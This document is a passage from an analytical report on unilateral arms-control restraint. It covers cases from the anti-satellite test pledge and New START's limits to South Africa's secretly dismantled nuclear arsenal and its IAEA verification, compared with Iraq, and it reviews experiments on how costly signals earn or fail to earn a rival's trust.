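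In an annex to Bidgood and Revill, Sarah Erickson reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed commitments not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and that Italy proposed in 2025 to consider a legally binding version. She acknowledges that the major space powers have not reciprocated. Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, only the United States has made the commitment. Most of the other countries that joined had no such weapon to give up.

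Washington also gave up little by making the pledge. The United States had already shown that it could hit a satellite, and it has more to lose from debris than any other country because it operates the most satellites. A hostile American government might well have made the same promise, so the pledge is weak evidence of American intentions towards Russia or China, though it may still make a future test more embarrassing for any government that carries one out. Erickson recommends repeated resolutions and regular reporting to make the promise look permanent. So far the General Assembly has endorsed the pledge only once, while Russia has every year since 2014 brought back its own resolution against being the first to place weapons in space.

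### Russia's missile moratorium

The United States announced its withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 1 February 2019, accusing Russia of violating it with the 9M729 ground-launched cruise missile. Vladimir Putin said the next day that Russia would not deploy missiles with the ranges the treaty banned (500 to 5,500 kilometres) in any region until American ones appeared there. That September he wrote to the leaders of several dozen states to explain the offer, and in October 2020 he added that Russia was ready for mutual inspections.

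Washington showed no interest until early 2022. NATO governments believed that Russia had already deployed the missile, so they saw the promise as an invitation to accept the violation. Russia had displayed the missile to foreign officials shortly before the treaty collapsed, but most NATO governments ignored the event. A static display could not have settled the dispute anyway, because the accusation concerned the missile's range.

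Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile specialist who also wrote for the annex, argues that the moratorium slowed the arms race in Europe somewhat and that Russia deployed no meaningful number of the missiles before mid-2025. He admits that critics could attribute this to a lack of industrial capacity. He also does not count the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that Russia fired at Ukraine in November 2024, as a deployment. He may be right by the wording of the promise, but the distinction would have reassured few European governments.

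Russia announced the end of the moratorium in August 2025, after the United States had temporarily sent missiles of this range abroad. The Oreshnik entered service in Belarus that December. The promise had covered deployment but not development, so Russian engineers could finish the weapon while the moratorium lasted.

### The offer to keep New START's limits

New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year of the other's sites, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but both governments kept to the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired on 5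 February 2026 if the United States did the same.

The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned the offer down. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal between the two countries to do nothing drastic for six months. TASS's *Moratorium on exceeding New START remains as long as US complies* reports that on 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Washington had not officially replied, but Russia would stay within the limits as long as the Americans did. In March, Stefanovich thought both sides were still observing the limits to some extent.

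Since then the position has weakened. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that by October 2026 the two countries had no treaty limiting their arsenals, no tacit understanding and no talks. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed only to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. On 5 December, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026), Lavrov said that going back to the old agreements would hardly be useful and that Russia had to reassess the situation, including French plans for nuclear deterrence in Europe. He did not announce that Russia had exceeded the limits, but he no longer treated them as worth preserving.

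The United States refused Russia's offer to keep the limits mainly because it does not want to restrict its own forces while China expands its arsenal. Stronger proof of Russian good faith would not have removed this objection. The offer was also a weak signal, because even a hostile Russian government would have been happy to make it. The United States has more warheads in storage that it could load onto existing missiles, so keeping the limits would have restricted it more than Russia.

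### What an unwritten exchange can hold

An unwritten exchange can move much faster than a treaty. Negotiators took about nine years to produce START, while Bush and Gorbachev exchanged promises in eight days, less than three months before the Soviet Union broke up. Signed treaties don't always last either. The two countries signed START II in 1993, but it never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002. American surface ships still carry no nuclear weapons, in keeping with Bush's promise.

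The steps in the 1991 exchange that lasted best were those where a government destroyed weapons it no longer wanted or moved them out of places where it could not protect them. Those steps were worthwhile whatever the other country did. A ceiling on weapons that both sides do want is much harder to maintain without a treaty, because each has to keep checking that the other is still below it. New START's inspectors could count the warheads on individual missiles, which satellites cannot do. Either country could now load extra warheads onto its missiles without the other being sure that it had.

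Treaties usually also require a government to give notice before it withdraws (six months for the INF Treaty), which gives the other side time to object or prepare. Russia ended its missile moratorium with a statement from the foreign ministry. A later government can also reinterpret an unwritten promise, as Moscow did in 2004, without having to admit that it has broken its word.

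## Can restraint carried out in secret be proved afterwards?

Bush and Gorbachev announced their nuclear cuts on television but let nobody inspect them. South Africa took its nuclear weapons apart in secret and admitted only in March 1993 that it had ever had any. It then invited inspectors to confirm that they were gone, and most governments came to accept this. In 1991 Iraq also destroyed weapons in secret, but it never convinced the United States, which invaded in 2003 expecting to find such weapons.

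### Six bombs and the core of a seventh

In the 1970s South Africa built a pilot plant to enrich uranium from its mines. The plant raised the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains an explosion, from about 0.7% to 80% or more. Engineers used the enriched uranium in the simplest kind of nuclear bomb, the gun-type, in which an explosive charge fires one piece of uranium into another. The Hiroshima bomb worked this way, and its designers did not need to test it first. South Africa could therefore have a bomb without setting off an explosion that others would detect.

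Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, describes the three-stage strategy the government adopted in April 1978. At first, it would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States that it had them. If no one then intervened, it would announce the weapons publicly or set one off underground. The government never went beyond the first stage.

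The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, later reconstructed the chronology. According to its report *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South African engineers finished a demonstration device in 1979, a deliverable prototype in 1982 and four more devices between 1987 and 1989. They had also made the uranium core of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, decided in November to end the programme, and ordered in writing on 26 February 1990 that the weapons be dismantled. Dismantling of the first device began that July. On 10 July 1991 South Africa joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. De Klerk told Parliament about the programme on 24 March 1993.

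He also said that South Africa had fully dismantled the weapons before it joined the treaty. That was not quite true, because the last of the uranium went back to the Atomic Energy Corporation on the night of 5 September 1991, eight weeks after South Africa joined. It is less certain when the rest of the hardware was dismantled. Stumpf, who chaired the committee in charge, writes that dismantling was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the IAEA team that checked South Africa's account, says in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the weapons stayed intact in storage, without their uranium, until 1993, in case the government wanted to start again. If he is right, for a year and a half South Africa had six bombs that lacked only their uranium, which it kept about 15 kilometres away.

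### How do you show that nothing is missing?

South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and facilities in October 1991, without mentioning weapons. Inspectors can check fairly easily that such a list is correct by weighing and sampling what is on it. Checking that it is complete is much harder, because finding no undeclared material does not prove that none exists. Inspectors therefore have to work out how much material the country ever produced and see whether the declared stock matches. A claim to have deleted an AI model is hard to verify for a similar reason, since a copy may survive elsewhere.

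All the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave in either the enriched product or the depleted uranium left over as waste, unless some is lost or remains in the pipes. In principle, inspectors who know how much went in and how much is in the waste can therefore calculate how much should be in the product.

South Africa had measured its enriched uranium precisely, but not its waste, which had little value. The waste filled several hundred cylinders, in layers of differing composition. In *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1994) calculated the resulting uncertainty from figures that South African officials had published. The plant left about 370 tonnes of waste, containing on average 0.456% uranium-235, with an uncertainty of 0.071 percentage points, or 263 kilograms of uranium-235. Doubling that margin, the usual way to reach about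 95% confidence, gives 526 kilograms.

Cochran estimated that South Africa had made enough highly enriched uranium for 12 Hiroshima-type bombs, at roughly 60 kilograms each. The margin of error was therefore equal to about nine bombs' worth. The gap that the inspectors found was much smaller. South African officials said that the margin of error was more than five times the gap, from which Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kilograms of uranium-235 appeared to be missing, enough for one or two bombs. Because the gap was well within the margin of error, it was not evidence of cheating, but the uranium balance could not rule cheating out either.

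The inspectors also estimated how much the plant could have produced. South Africa first offered only the plant's operating records. The IAEA team judged these insufficient and also got the accounts, import figures and electricity consumption since 1980. Inspectors compared these with logs showing which parts of the plant had been running and when. They could see, for instance, the long stoppage after August 1979, when the uranium gas reacted violently with the hydrogen that carried it through the plant. Someone hiding a few bombs' worth of uranium would have had to falsify many kinds of record consistently with one another over 15 years.

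The inspectors were lucky to have these papers, because safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, and the South African plants had kept many from the mid-1970s. The records also helped to explain why the plant had made less than outsiders might have expected. Technical problems had reduced its output of weapon-grade uranium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015). In September 1993, after making further visits and reviewing many thousands of records, the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced. It had also greatly reduced the apparent discrepancy, partly by accounting for chemical losses peculiar to the South African process. A smaller question about a second plant, which made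 reactor fuel, was still open.

### What inspectors missed before the admission

A year earlier, acting on information they had received, the inspectors had asked to see Vastrap, a site in the Kalahari Desert where Soviet and American satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in 1977. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a corrugated metal building on a concrete floor, which the inspectors' hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence that anyone had used the site for nuclear tests. Stumpf later revealed that in 1987 the government had put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the two test shafts, almost certainly the same building the inspectors had stood in.

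South Africa had never carried out a nuclear test there, so the finding was literally correct. The inspectors also visited Building 5000 at the Pelindaba research centre, near Pretoria, which their hosts described as an abandoned facility for reactor research. Staff there had experimented with bringing uranium close to a chain reaction as part of the weapons work. Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the September 1992 report contained no sign of a weapons programme. The report concluded only that there was no evidence of anything missing from South Africa's declaration.

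Although inspectors had full access to the plants and willing hosts, they did not discover that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons until de Klerk disclosed it.

### What they could check afterwards

On 17 March 1993, a week before his speech, de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished on 23 March. Destroying the bomb designs was a sensible precaution against theft, but it also removed evidence of what South Africa had built. The Circle factory near Pretoria, which assembled most of the bombs, kept a log book for each device so that outsiders could confirm the history. When the IAEA team arrived in April, it found that the serial numbers on surviving parts matched these books and handwritten lists of what workers had taken apart.

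Nobody had documented the dismantling of the demonstration device or the experimental models. Staff had also not recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experiments, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. The records of weapon-grade uranium were better. An independent auditor, the retired physicist Wynand Mouton, had checked its removal from the weapons and its return, and the IAEA's audit of the transfers found that all of it had come back.

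South Africa promised access "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and the team visited every site it asked to see, including several South Africa had not listed. The team also interviewed the people who had run the programme. It could not ask about foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions, or about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley says these limits did little harm, and that South Africans sometimes ignored them in private conversation.

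He describes one good test of the South Africans' honesty. At a military site near Potchefstroom, engineers had set off a conventional explosion, without enriched uranium, to develop a more advanced design. The inspectors picked up a metal fragment there and were surprised to find traces of highly enriched uranium on it. They questioned the South Africans without revealing what they had found. The South Africans answered that workers had machined the metal parts on the same lathes as the uranium for the bombs, which explained the traces.

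Kelley was the only IAEA employee cleared to examine bomb designs, and he could not share them with his own agency. He gave the director general a summary without design details. The IAEA's conclusions about the designs therefore depended largely on one American and, during the June visit, a Russian specialist. This restriction was necessary to keep inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons from learning how to build them, but it limited what the agency could prove to anyone else.

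The team also recommended that South Africa destroy more of the evidence, by cutting up any remaining parts, photographs and drawings that could reveal the shape of the uranium core and destroying the archive after three months. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete. The agency's standard was that reopening the shafts should be harder or more expensive than digging new ones.

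In September 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that any sensitive part of the programme survived in usable form. Kelley, however, calls the destruction haphazard. Workers damaged the gun barrels beyond reuse but left other parts in storage. The agency locked away its team's notes and photographs, shared them with no government, and later lost most of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Inspectors had revisited the main sites in 2004, but the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that it had no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities in South Africa.

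### What the silence cost

South Africa's neighbours and the great powers did not know about de Klerk's decision for more than three years, so they could not respond to it. Joining the treaty was public, but it was an ambiguous signal. The CIA's *South Africa* (1988) had already pointed out that the country could preserve its weapons option by keeping only part of its highly enriched uranium. American intelligence had never penetrated the programme's secrecy, according to documents published by the National Security Archive, so Washington had no reliable count of the bombs to compare with South Africa's declaration.

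The discrepancies in the uranium accounts made matters worse. Washington had "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance, according to an American government report of January 1993 quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*. De Klerk's announcement in March revived old questions about South Africa's conduct and raised new ones about its plans for the uranium from the bombs. Some suspicion was reasonable, since the government that now promised openness had shown inspectors the shed at Vastrap only months before and told them it was a store.

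Stumpf defends the silence, arguing that the treaty applies only from the day a state joins, so South Africa had no legal duty to mention weapons it had already dismantled. He complains that the pressure during the investigation was unnecessary and might in other circumstances have derailed the process. But the silence caused much of that pressure. The United States had let reporters watch it destroy its germ weapons, and South Africa could have invited a few cleared inspectors to watch its engineers remove the uranium from each bomb. The inspectors could have counted and weighed six cores. After the engineers had melted the uranium into ingots, inspectors could only infer how many bombs it had come from.

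De Klerk also had reasons to keep quiet. If he had announced the dismantling in 1990, his own hardliners would have learned that he was giving up the bomb just as he opened talks with the main opposition movement, the African National Congress (ANC). An announcement would also have drawn attention to several hundred kilograms of weapon-usable uranium. Secrecy probably made the dismantling easier, although it made it harder to prove.

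### Why did de Klerk give up the bombs?

Stumpf attributes the decision to the easing of the threat on South Africa's borders at the end of the 1980s and the ceasefire that took hold in the Angolan war in 1989. In his account, the bombs had become a liability, and joining the treaty would help to end the country's isolation. Stumpf knew the decision at first hand, but he was a senior official defending its history, and he sometimes made it look smoother than it was. He writes that the bombs were completed at "an orderly pace", whereas Kelley says that a safety defect prevented the factory from delivering any usable weapons between 1982 and 1988.

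Kelley thinks the programme was failing before de Klerk took office. The armed forces had little use for a few bombs in a war fought in open country, and may have resented the cost. The government had capped the arsenal at seven bombs in 1985. On this account, few people with power still wanted the programme when de Klerk ended it.

In a 2001 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Peter Liberman compared three explanations: the easing of the military threat, the interests of the agencies that built the bombs, and the effects of international pressure on a reforming government. He found that none was sufficient by itself. More recently, the historian Robin Möser has used declassified files to reconstruct the diplomacy around the treaty. The resulting account gives more weight to the long negotiations with the United States and other powers than Stumpf's does.

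Many people have also suspected that de Klerk's government wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of a future ANC government, a motive Stumpf does not mention. De Klerk's written order came 15 days after he released Nelson Mandela, the ANC leader, from prison, although he had approved the plan in principle the previous November. The destruction of the hardware and documents in March 1993, thirteen months before the first election open to all races, fits this motive better. But the government kept the uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to make, even though the United States was considering buying it. A government determined to deny its successors a bomb would probably have sold it. Mandela's government inherited the uranium, and BusinessTech, a South African news site, reported that a later president did not agree when Barack Obama twice asked him to give it up.

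Destroying the weapons was weak evidence of de Klerk's intentions, because a government that wished its neighbours harm might have done the same if it expected to lose power. His intentions mattered less than usual, though, since he would soon be out of office. The coming election also made cheating riskier, because new ministers would have access to the files and staff, and strong reason to expose any stockpile the apartheid government had hidden.

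### Iraq's secret destruction

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in April 1991 to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles and to give them up under international supervision. Iraq declared some of them and hid others. That summer it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, keeping few usable records. It told inspectors about the destroyed missiles and chemical weapons in 1992, but denied until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August, Iraqi officials handed over hundreds of thousands of pages that inspectors had been seeking for years.

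By January 2003 the inspectors in Iraq faced gaps like the one in South Africa's uranium accounts. An Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs against Iran than it had claimed. Iraq also said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but it could offer no convincing proof. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, had led the IAEA during the South African investigation. He told the Security Council that South Africa had welcomed inspection as a way to build confidence, while Iraq still did not seem to have accepted that it had to disarm.

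The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It also learned that scientists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces. They could have explained one of the largest gaps in Iraq's account, but they never told UN inspectors because they feared how he would react. In South Africa, by contrast, the engineers answered questions with their president's public permission.

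The type of weapon mattered too. Work with uranium leaves waste, electricity bills and traces on lathes, which inspectors can compare years later. Anthrax poured into the ground leaves much less to measure. Even in Iraq, inspectors could settle the nuclear question more easily than the biological one. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed.

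Both governments had misled inspectors, but South Africa corrected its account voluntarily and all at once, while Iraq usually admitted things only after inspectors or defectors had exposed them. Each late admission gave inspectors another reason to doubt the next denial. The survey group also concluded, partly from interviews with captured officials, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. He could not easily prove to the United States that he had none while keeping Iran unsure.

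Better records might still not have prevented the war. Removing Saddam had been American policy since 1998, whereas Washington wanted de Klerk's reforms to succeed. The survey group judged that Saddam had hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and even a perfect account of what Iraq destroyed in 1991 would not have removed the suspicion that he intended to.

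## What distinguishes restraint that was believed from restraint that was not?

The six main episodes differ in several ways at once. In the table, cost means what a hostile government in the sender's position would have lost by taking the step.

| Case | Sincere in hindsight? | Cost | Reversible? | Visible to the rival? | Weapons cycle | Relations | Announcement | Who believed it | What followed |
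|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low | Easily | Yes | Large US test series just finished | Tense, but easing after the Cuban crisis | Public speech | Unclear, though Khrushchev answered | Partial test ban within eight weeks |
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Yes | Low | Slowly | Destruction yes, private laboratories no | Tested weapons, small stock | Hostile, with some interest in talks | Public statement, no sign of private notice to Moscow | Few Soviet officers, by later accounts | Treaty in 1972, larger secret Soviet programme |
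| Soviet test halt, 1985 | Largely | Low, then rising | At any time | Yes, except very small explosions | Soviet programme slowing, US programme under way | Distrustful, slowly improving | Private letter, broadcast a day later | Part of the Western public, few US officials | No joint halt, later talks on testing |
| Soviet troop cuts, 1988 | Yes | High | Slowly | Tanks yes, total numbers no | Large forces, weak economy | Good with Reagan, wary with Bush's team | Surprise speech at the UN | Reagan already trusted Gorbachev, Bush's advisers came round in 1989 | Withdrawals, treaty on conventional forces in 1990 |
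| US nuclear cuts, 1991 | Mostly | Low to moderate | Bombers quickly, destroyed shells slowly | Bombers yes, stored warheads no | Both sides near the end of modernisation | Warm | Envoy, telephone call, then television | Gorbachev, but not all his officials | Reply in eight days, deep cuts, later disputes |
| South African disarmament, 1990–93 | Yes, after early concealment | Low for a government about to lose power | Partly, since it kept the uranium | Not until 1993 | Small arsenal, little military demand | Easing | Speech to parliament, three years late | Inspectors and most governments | Formal IAEA conclusion in 2010 |

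### Which features track belief?

All six governments did most of what they promised, but reactions ranged from Gorbachev's quick reply to Bush to the disbelief that Soviet weapons scientists later described. The gap between what a government did and what its rival believed is clearest in the biological renunciation, where American workers destroyed the stocks but many Soviet officers still thought the programme had moved elsewhere. Leaders also sometimes trust false promises, as Chamberlain did with Hitler's in 1938. Since none of the six governments was simply bluffing, the table cannot show how often a rival would have caught a bluff.

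A government's response also did not always show whether it believed the other side. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons although much of its military doubted that the Americans had given theirs up. In 1985 an American official could have believed Gorbachev and still opposed a joint halt, because the United States wanted to keep testing. Judging belief by the response would probably overstate how persuasive Kennedy's halt was and understate how persuasive Gorbachev's was.

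How much a state sacrificed is a poor guide to whether its restraint was believed. The Soviet troop cuts of 1988 would have hurt a hostile sender more than any other step in the table, yet Bush's advisers first treated them as rhetoric. Bush's own cuts gave up less and drew a response in eight days. Sacrifice does help explain the 1988 case, where the advisers changed their minds partly as the tanks left and the Soviet army began to give up what had been promised.

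It is also unclear whether rivals are more likely to believe steps that are hard to reverse. Gorbachev could have ended his test halt at any time, while the United States had destroyed its germ weapons and converted the plants, yet rivals doubted both steps. Gorbachev matched Bush's decision to take bombers off alert, even though crews could have quickly put them back on. Bidgood and Revill advise choosing steps that are hard to undo, but their three cases support this advice less well than the theory of costly signals does.

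Openness seems to have helped when the rival could see what it doubted. Soviet observers could follow the destruction of American biological weapons stocks, but they suspected that work continued in universities and private firms. Seismometers could detect Soviet nuclear tests, but Reagan's officials doubted Gorbachev's motives. In South Africa, inspectors wanted to know whether uranium was missing, and operating logs and electricity records helped them find out. The withdrawal of tanks from Hungary showed that Gorbachev could carry out his promise, but not who would succeed him. A sender can therefore ask whether its rival would see anything different if the suspicion were true. If not, more openness of the same kind will not help.

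The stage of the weapons cycle is a better guide to whether the other side matched a step than to whether it believed the step. Kennedy had just finished a test series, and in 1991 both countries had nearly finished modernising, whereas in 1985 only the Soviet programme was slowing. A government can match a step more easily once it has built what it wanted, but matching it then reveals less about its intentions.

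The state of relations corresponds more closely than any other feature to whether restraint was believed, with 1985 and 1991 at the two extremes. It is also the least useful feature to a sender, who usually shows restraint in order to improve relations. Private notice is a weaker guide, because Reagan and Gorbachev were both told privately before the public and reacted in opposite ways.

### How far can so few cases go?

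Bidgood and Revill draw eight general lessons from the cases of 1969, 1985 and 1991. They present these as hypotheses and warn that it is hard to generalise far from three American and Soviet examples. They recommend that a government trying to rebuild trust give private notice and act when the step will most affect its rival. In their view, one that hopes for a reply should act when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, and build on a recent agreement. One that wants a new treaty should define exactly what it is giving up, say what it will seek in negotiations, and show publicly that it has kept its word even if nobody reciprocates.

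The advice on timing is plausible, but the paper's account of 1991 is more cautious than its conclusion. According to that account, it "remains unclear" how far the state of weapons development influenced Bush's initiatives. The background fits the paper's hypothesis. NATO had already cut its shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe by more than a third over the previous decade, and the Soviet Union apparently had no new long-range missiles or bombers in development. But relations were also warm in 1991, whereas in 1985 Gorbachev was almost unknown to most of Reagan's officials, so the three cases cannot show how much the timing mattered.

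Adding three more cases helps only a little. If each of the seven features in the table were a coin toss unrelated to belief, there would still be about a 20% chance that at least one matched belief, or its opposite, in all six cases. There would be about an 80% chance that at least one did so in five or more. Real features are not independent coin tosses, so these figures are rough, but anyone who searches six cases for a pattern will probably find one.

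According to the paper, now is a poor time for unilateral nuclear steps because the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are enlarging them. It predicts better opportunities once funding and political support for those programmes level off, and argues that there is more room for unilateral steps now in space security and biological weapons. These views follow from the paper's hypothesis about timing, so they are no better supported than that hypothesis.

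### If trust must come first, what does a signal add?

Bidgood and Revill argue that a signal needs some prior trust, but also that governments may need unilateral steps where distrust is too deep for cooperation. If both claims are true, such signals seem to work only where governments need them least.

By Bayes' rule, a signal can persuade a rival only if the rival already has some trust in the sender, but a stronger signal requires less of it. Suppose the rival will cooperate once it is at least 50% confident that the sender is peaceful. If peaceful senders make a gesture ten times as often as hostile ones, a starting confidence of about 9% is enough. If the ratio is only 9 to 8, the rival must already be about 47% confident.

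This calculation treats the rival's initial trust and its reading of the gesture as separate, but in practice one can affect the other. Yefim Smirnov probably took the American renunciation for a trick because he valued the weapons so highly. Someone who reasons this way thinks hostile senders are as likely as peaceful ones to make any given gesture, so the ratio falls to one and repeating the gesture does not change their trust.

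Restraint can be useful to a government whose rival doubts it. The rival government includes people who want to negotiate or save money, and a concession gives them an argument even if their generals reject it. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that unilateral steps may not lead to negotiated agreements, but that they help by gaining time and creating "pockets of predictability" when tension is high. For this, a rival needs to know only what the sender will refrain from doing for the next few months, which is much easier to establish than the sender's long-term aims.

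The receiver of a gesture can also ask questions about it. Tong Zhao, another contributor, suggests that other governments should ask Beijing about the issues that determine whether its promise never to use nuclear weapons first is credible, instead of dismissing the promise. Reagan's officials could have asked Gorbachev in 1985 what tests he was giving up and how long he could go without testing. His answers would have been partly propaganda, but the Americans could have checked some of them against later events.

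### Does the kind of cost matter?

Unlike historical cases, experiments can vary one feature while holding the others constant. From the 1970s the American social psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues used experiments to test Osgood's strategy of small announced concessions. Volunteers, many of them students, played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by competing but both do better if both cooperate. The opponent often followed a script written by the experimenters. In some versions it announced that it would cooperate, did so and invited the volunteer to join in. In others it copied the volunteer's last move or followed another fixed pattern.

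Volunteers generally cooperated more when their opponent announced cooperation and then carried it out, and Lindskold judged in a 1978 review that the laboratory evidence largely supported Osgood. But volunteers learned at once what the other player had done, and that player was not scripted to win their trust and exploit it later. The experiments therefore show that open, consistent cooperation invites cooperation, but they are much weaker evidence that people can tell a sincere opponent from one who cooperates only to cheat later.

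In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek tested which kinds of cost make a message credible. Quek sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. Fearon had already described two of the four kinds, sunk costs and tied hands, and Quek added the others. The examples below apply these categories to restraint.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example | When it improved credibility |
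|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens later | Destroying a stockpile | Only when the cost was high |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Publicly pledging never to rebuild | Only when the cost was high |
| Instalment | Later, even if it keeps its word | Housing officers brought home from abroad | Only when the cost was high |
| Reducible | Now, but recoverable if it keeps its word | Converting a weapons plant to civilian use that will repay the expense | Even when the cost was low |

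Instalment costs, the costs of a signal that fall due in the future, are easy to overlook. Quek's main example is a nuclear base that the United States builds abroad to show that it will defend an ally. Equipping existing airbases to hold the weapons cost $384 million in total, and Quek roughly estimates that running a single base costs $260 million a year. An observer who counted only the cost of equipping the bases would miss most of what the commitment costs over a decade. But a government can stop paying some instalment costs, so they may reassure a rival only if something else makes the government keep its commitment.

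For three of the four kinds of cost, participants found a low-cost signal no more credible than a costless one, and only a high-cost signal was more credible. Osgood's strategy begins with small steps, so if the same holds for a series of concessions, the first few may earn almost no trust, and the sender may give up before reaching a step that would. However, Quek framed the problem mainly around threats and resolve, and observers may judge a promise of restraint differently.

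An earlier paper, Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible* (2016), found in three controlled experiments that senders and receivers treated sunk costs differently. A government can therefore overestimate how much a rival will infer from its sacrifice, especially when its officials have argued for months over what they are giving up.

### Do hawks and doves read the same concession differently?

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) argue in *The Price of Peace* that costly signals can drive observers further apart. They ran two survey experiments on Americans about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's concessions polarised opinion because the people most likely to revise their view of Iran were those who needed reassurance least. *The Price of Peace* attributes this to motivated scepticism, the habit of looking harder for faults in evidence that one dislikes.

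Some of this divergence could appear without bias. Suppose a dove is 60% confident that a rival is peaceful, a hawk is 10% confident, and they agree that peaceful governments are three times as likely as hostile ones to make a certain concession. After the concession, the dove's confidence rises to 82% and the hawk's to 25%, so the gap grows from 50 points to 57. If the hawk thinks the ratio is only 1.2 to 1, the hawk's confidence rises only to 12%. That lower ratio could come from motivated scepticism or from a defensible view of what a hostile government would do. Either could explain why Weinberger and Shultz watched the same Soviet concessions and reached very different conclusions.

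*Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public, also found that participants took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see the removal of even a large part as conciliatory. The author calls this a negativity bias, though it could be partly sound reasoning, since a hostile state has good reason to fake a withdrawal while a peaceful one seldom has reason to fake a threat. Bush's advisers at first reacted similarly to the troop cuts Gorbachev announced in 1988, but many members of the Western public welcomed the announcement, perhaps because they already knew and liked him.

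### Does a record of restraint help?

A sender's past behaviour can supply some of the prior trust that a signal needs. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, study threats that come with a promise, such as "accept this demand and I will leave you alone". They argue that power makes the threat more believable but the promise less so, because a strong state can always make further demands. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for holding back when others comply.

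A preregistered survey experiment tested how a country's power and past restraint affect the credibility of its assurances. A nationally representative sample of Americans read about a hypothetical dispute with China, in versions that varied China's power and past restraint. Respondents then judged whether China would still contest the American military presence if the United States accepted its demand. A reputation for restraint raised the credibility of China's assurance by 0.34 on the study's scale (standard error 0.075), while greater power lowered it by 0.18 (standard error 0.076). Chance is an unlikely explanation for either effect, but their relative size changed with the statistical model.

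This suggests that a doubted signal can still make later ones more credible. If the sender keeps its promise, the step becomes part of its record, and observers may be less sceptical of the next one. Patell and Guest describe two ways this could work. Observers may expect a restrained state to remain restrained, or they may reason that it has a good reputation to lose. A record can also hurt a sender's credibility, as when Reagan's officials judged Gorbachev's test halt by what Khrushchev had done in 1961.

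The record of the state that receives the concession also matters. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear programme, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to overthrow him. The United States and its allies intervened against him in 2011, arguably breaking those assurances, as Cebul and colleagues note. A government now weighing whether to disarm has that example to consider, even if its own intentions are honest.

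### What can these experiments show about governments?

The survey experiments are better evidence about the direction of an effect, such as whether a reputation for restraint helps, than about its size. Respondents spend a few minutes on an invented crisis, without the months, intelligence reports and officials able to question the other side that a government has in a real one. The experiments also measure individual opinions, whereas a government's response emerges from argument among people who disagree. If a concession polarises officials, the response may depend on who holds office, which a sender cannot learn from a survey average.

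Professional training may make less difference than one would expect. Joshua Kertzer has found that elites and the general public tend to respond similarly to the same experiments. But similar survey answers do not mean similar conduct in office. Unlike survey respondents, MacEachin's CIA analysts had to consider what their superiors would accept.

The greater weakness for this report is that the studies of Iran, China and troop movements all recorded how Americans interpreted a foreign government's actions. They offer little direct evidence of how Russian or Chinese officials would interpret American restraint, which is the kind of judgment Soviet officers had to make in 1969.

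## Are the famous cases a fair sample?
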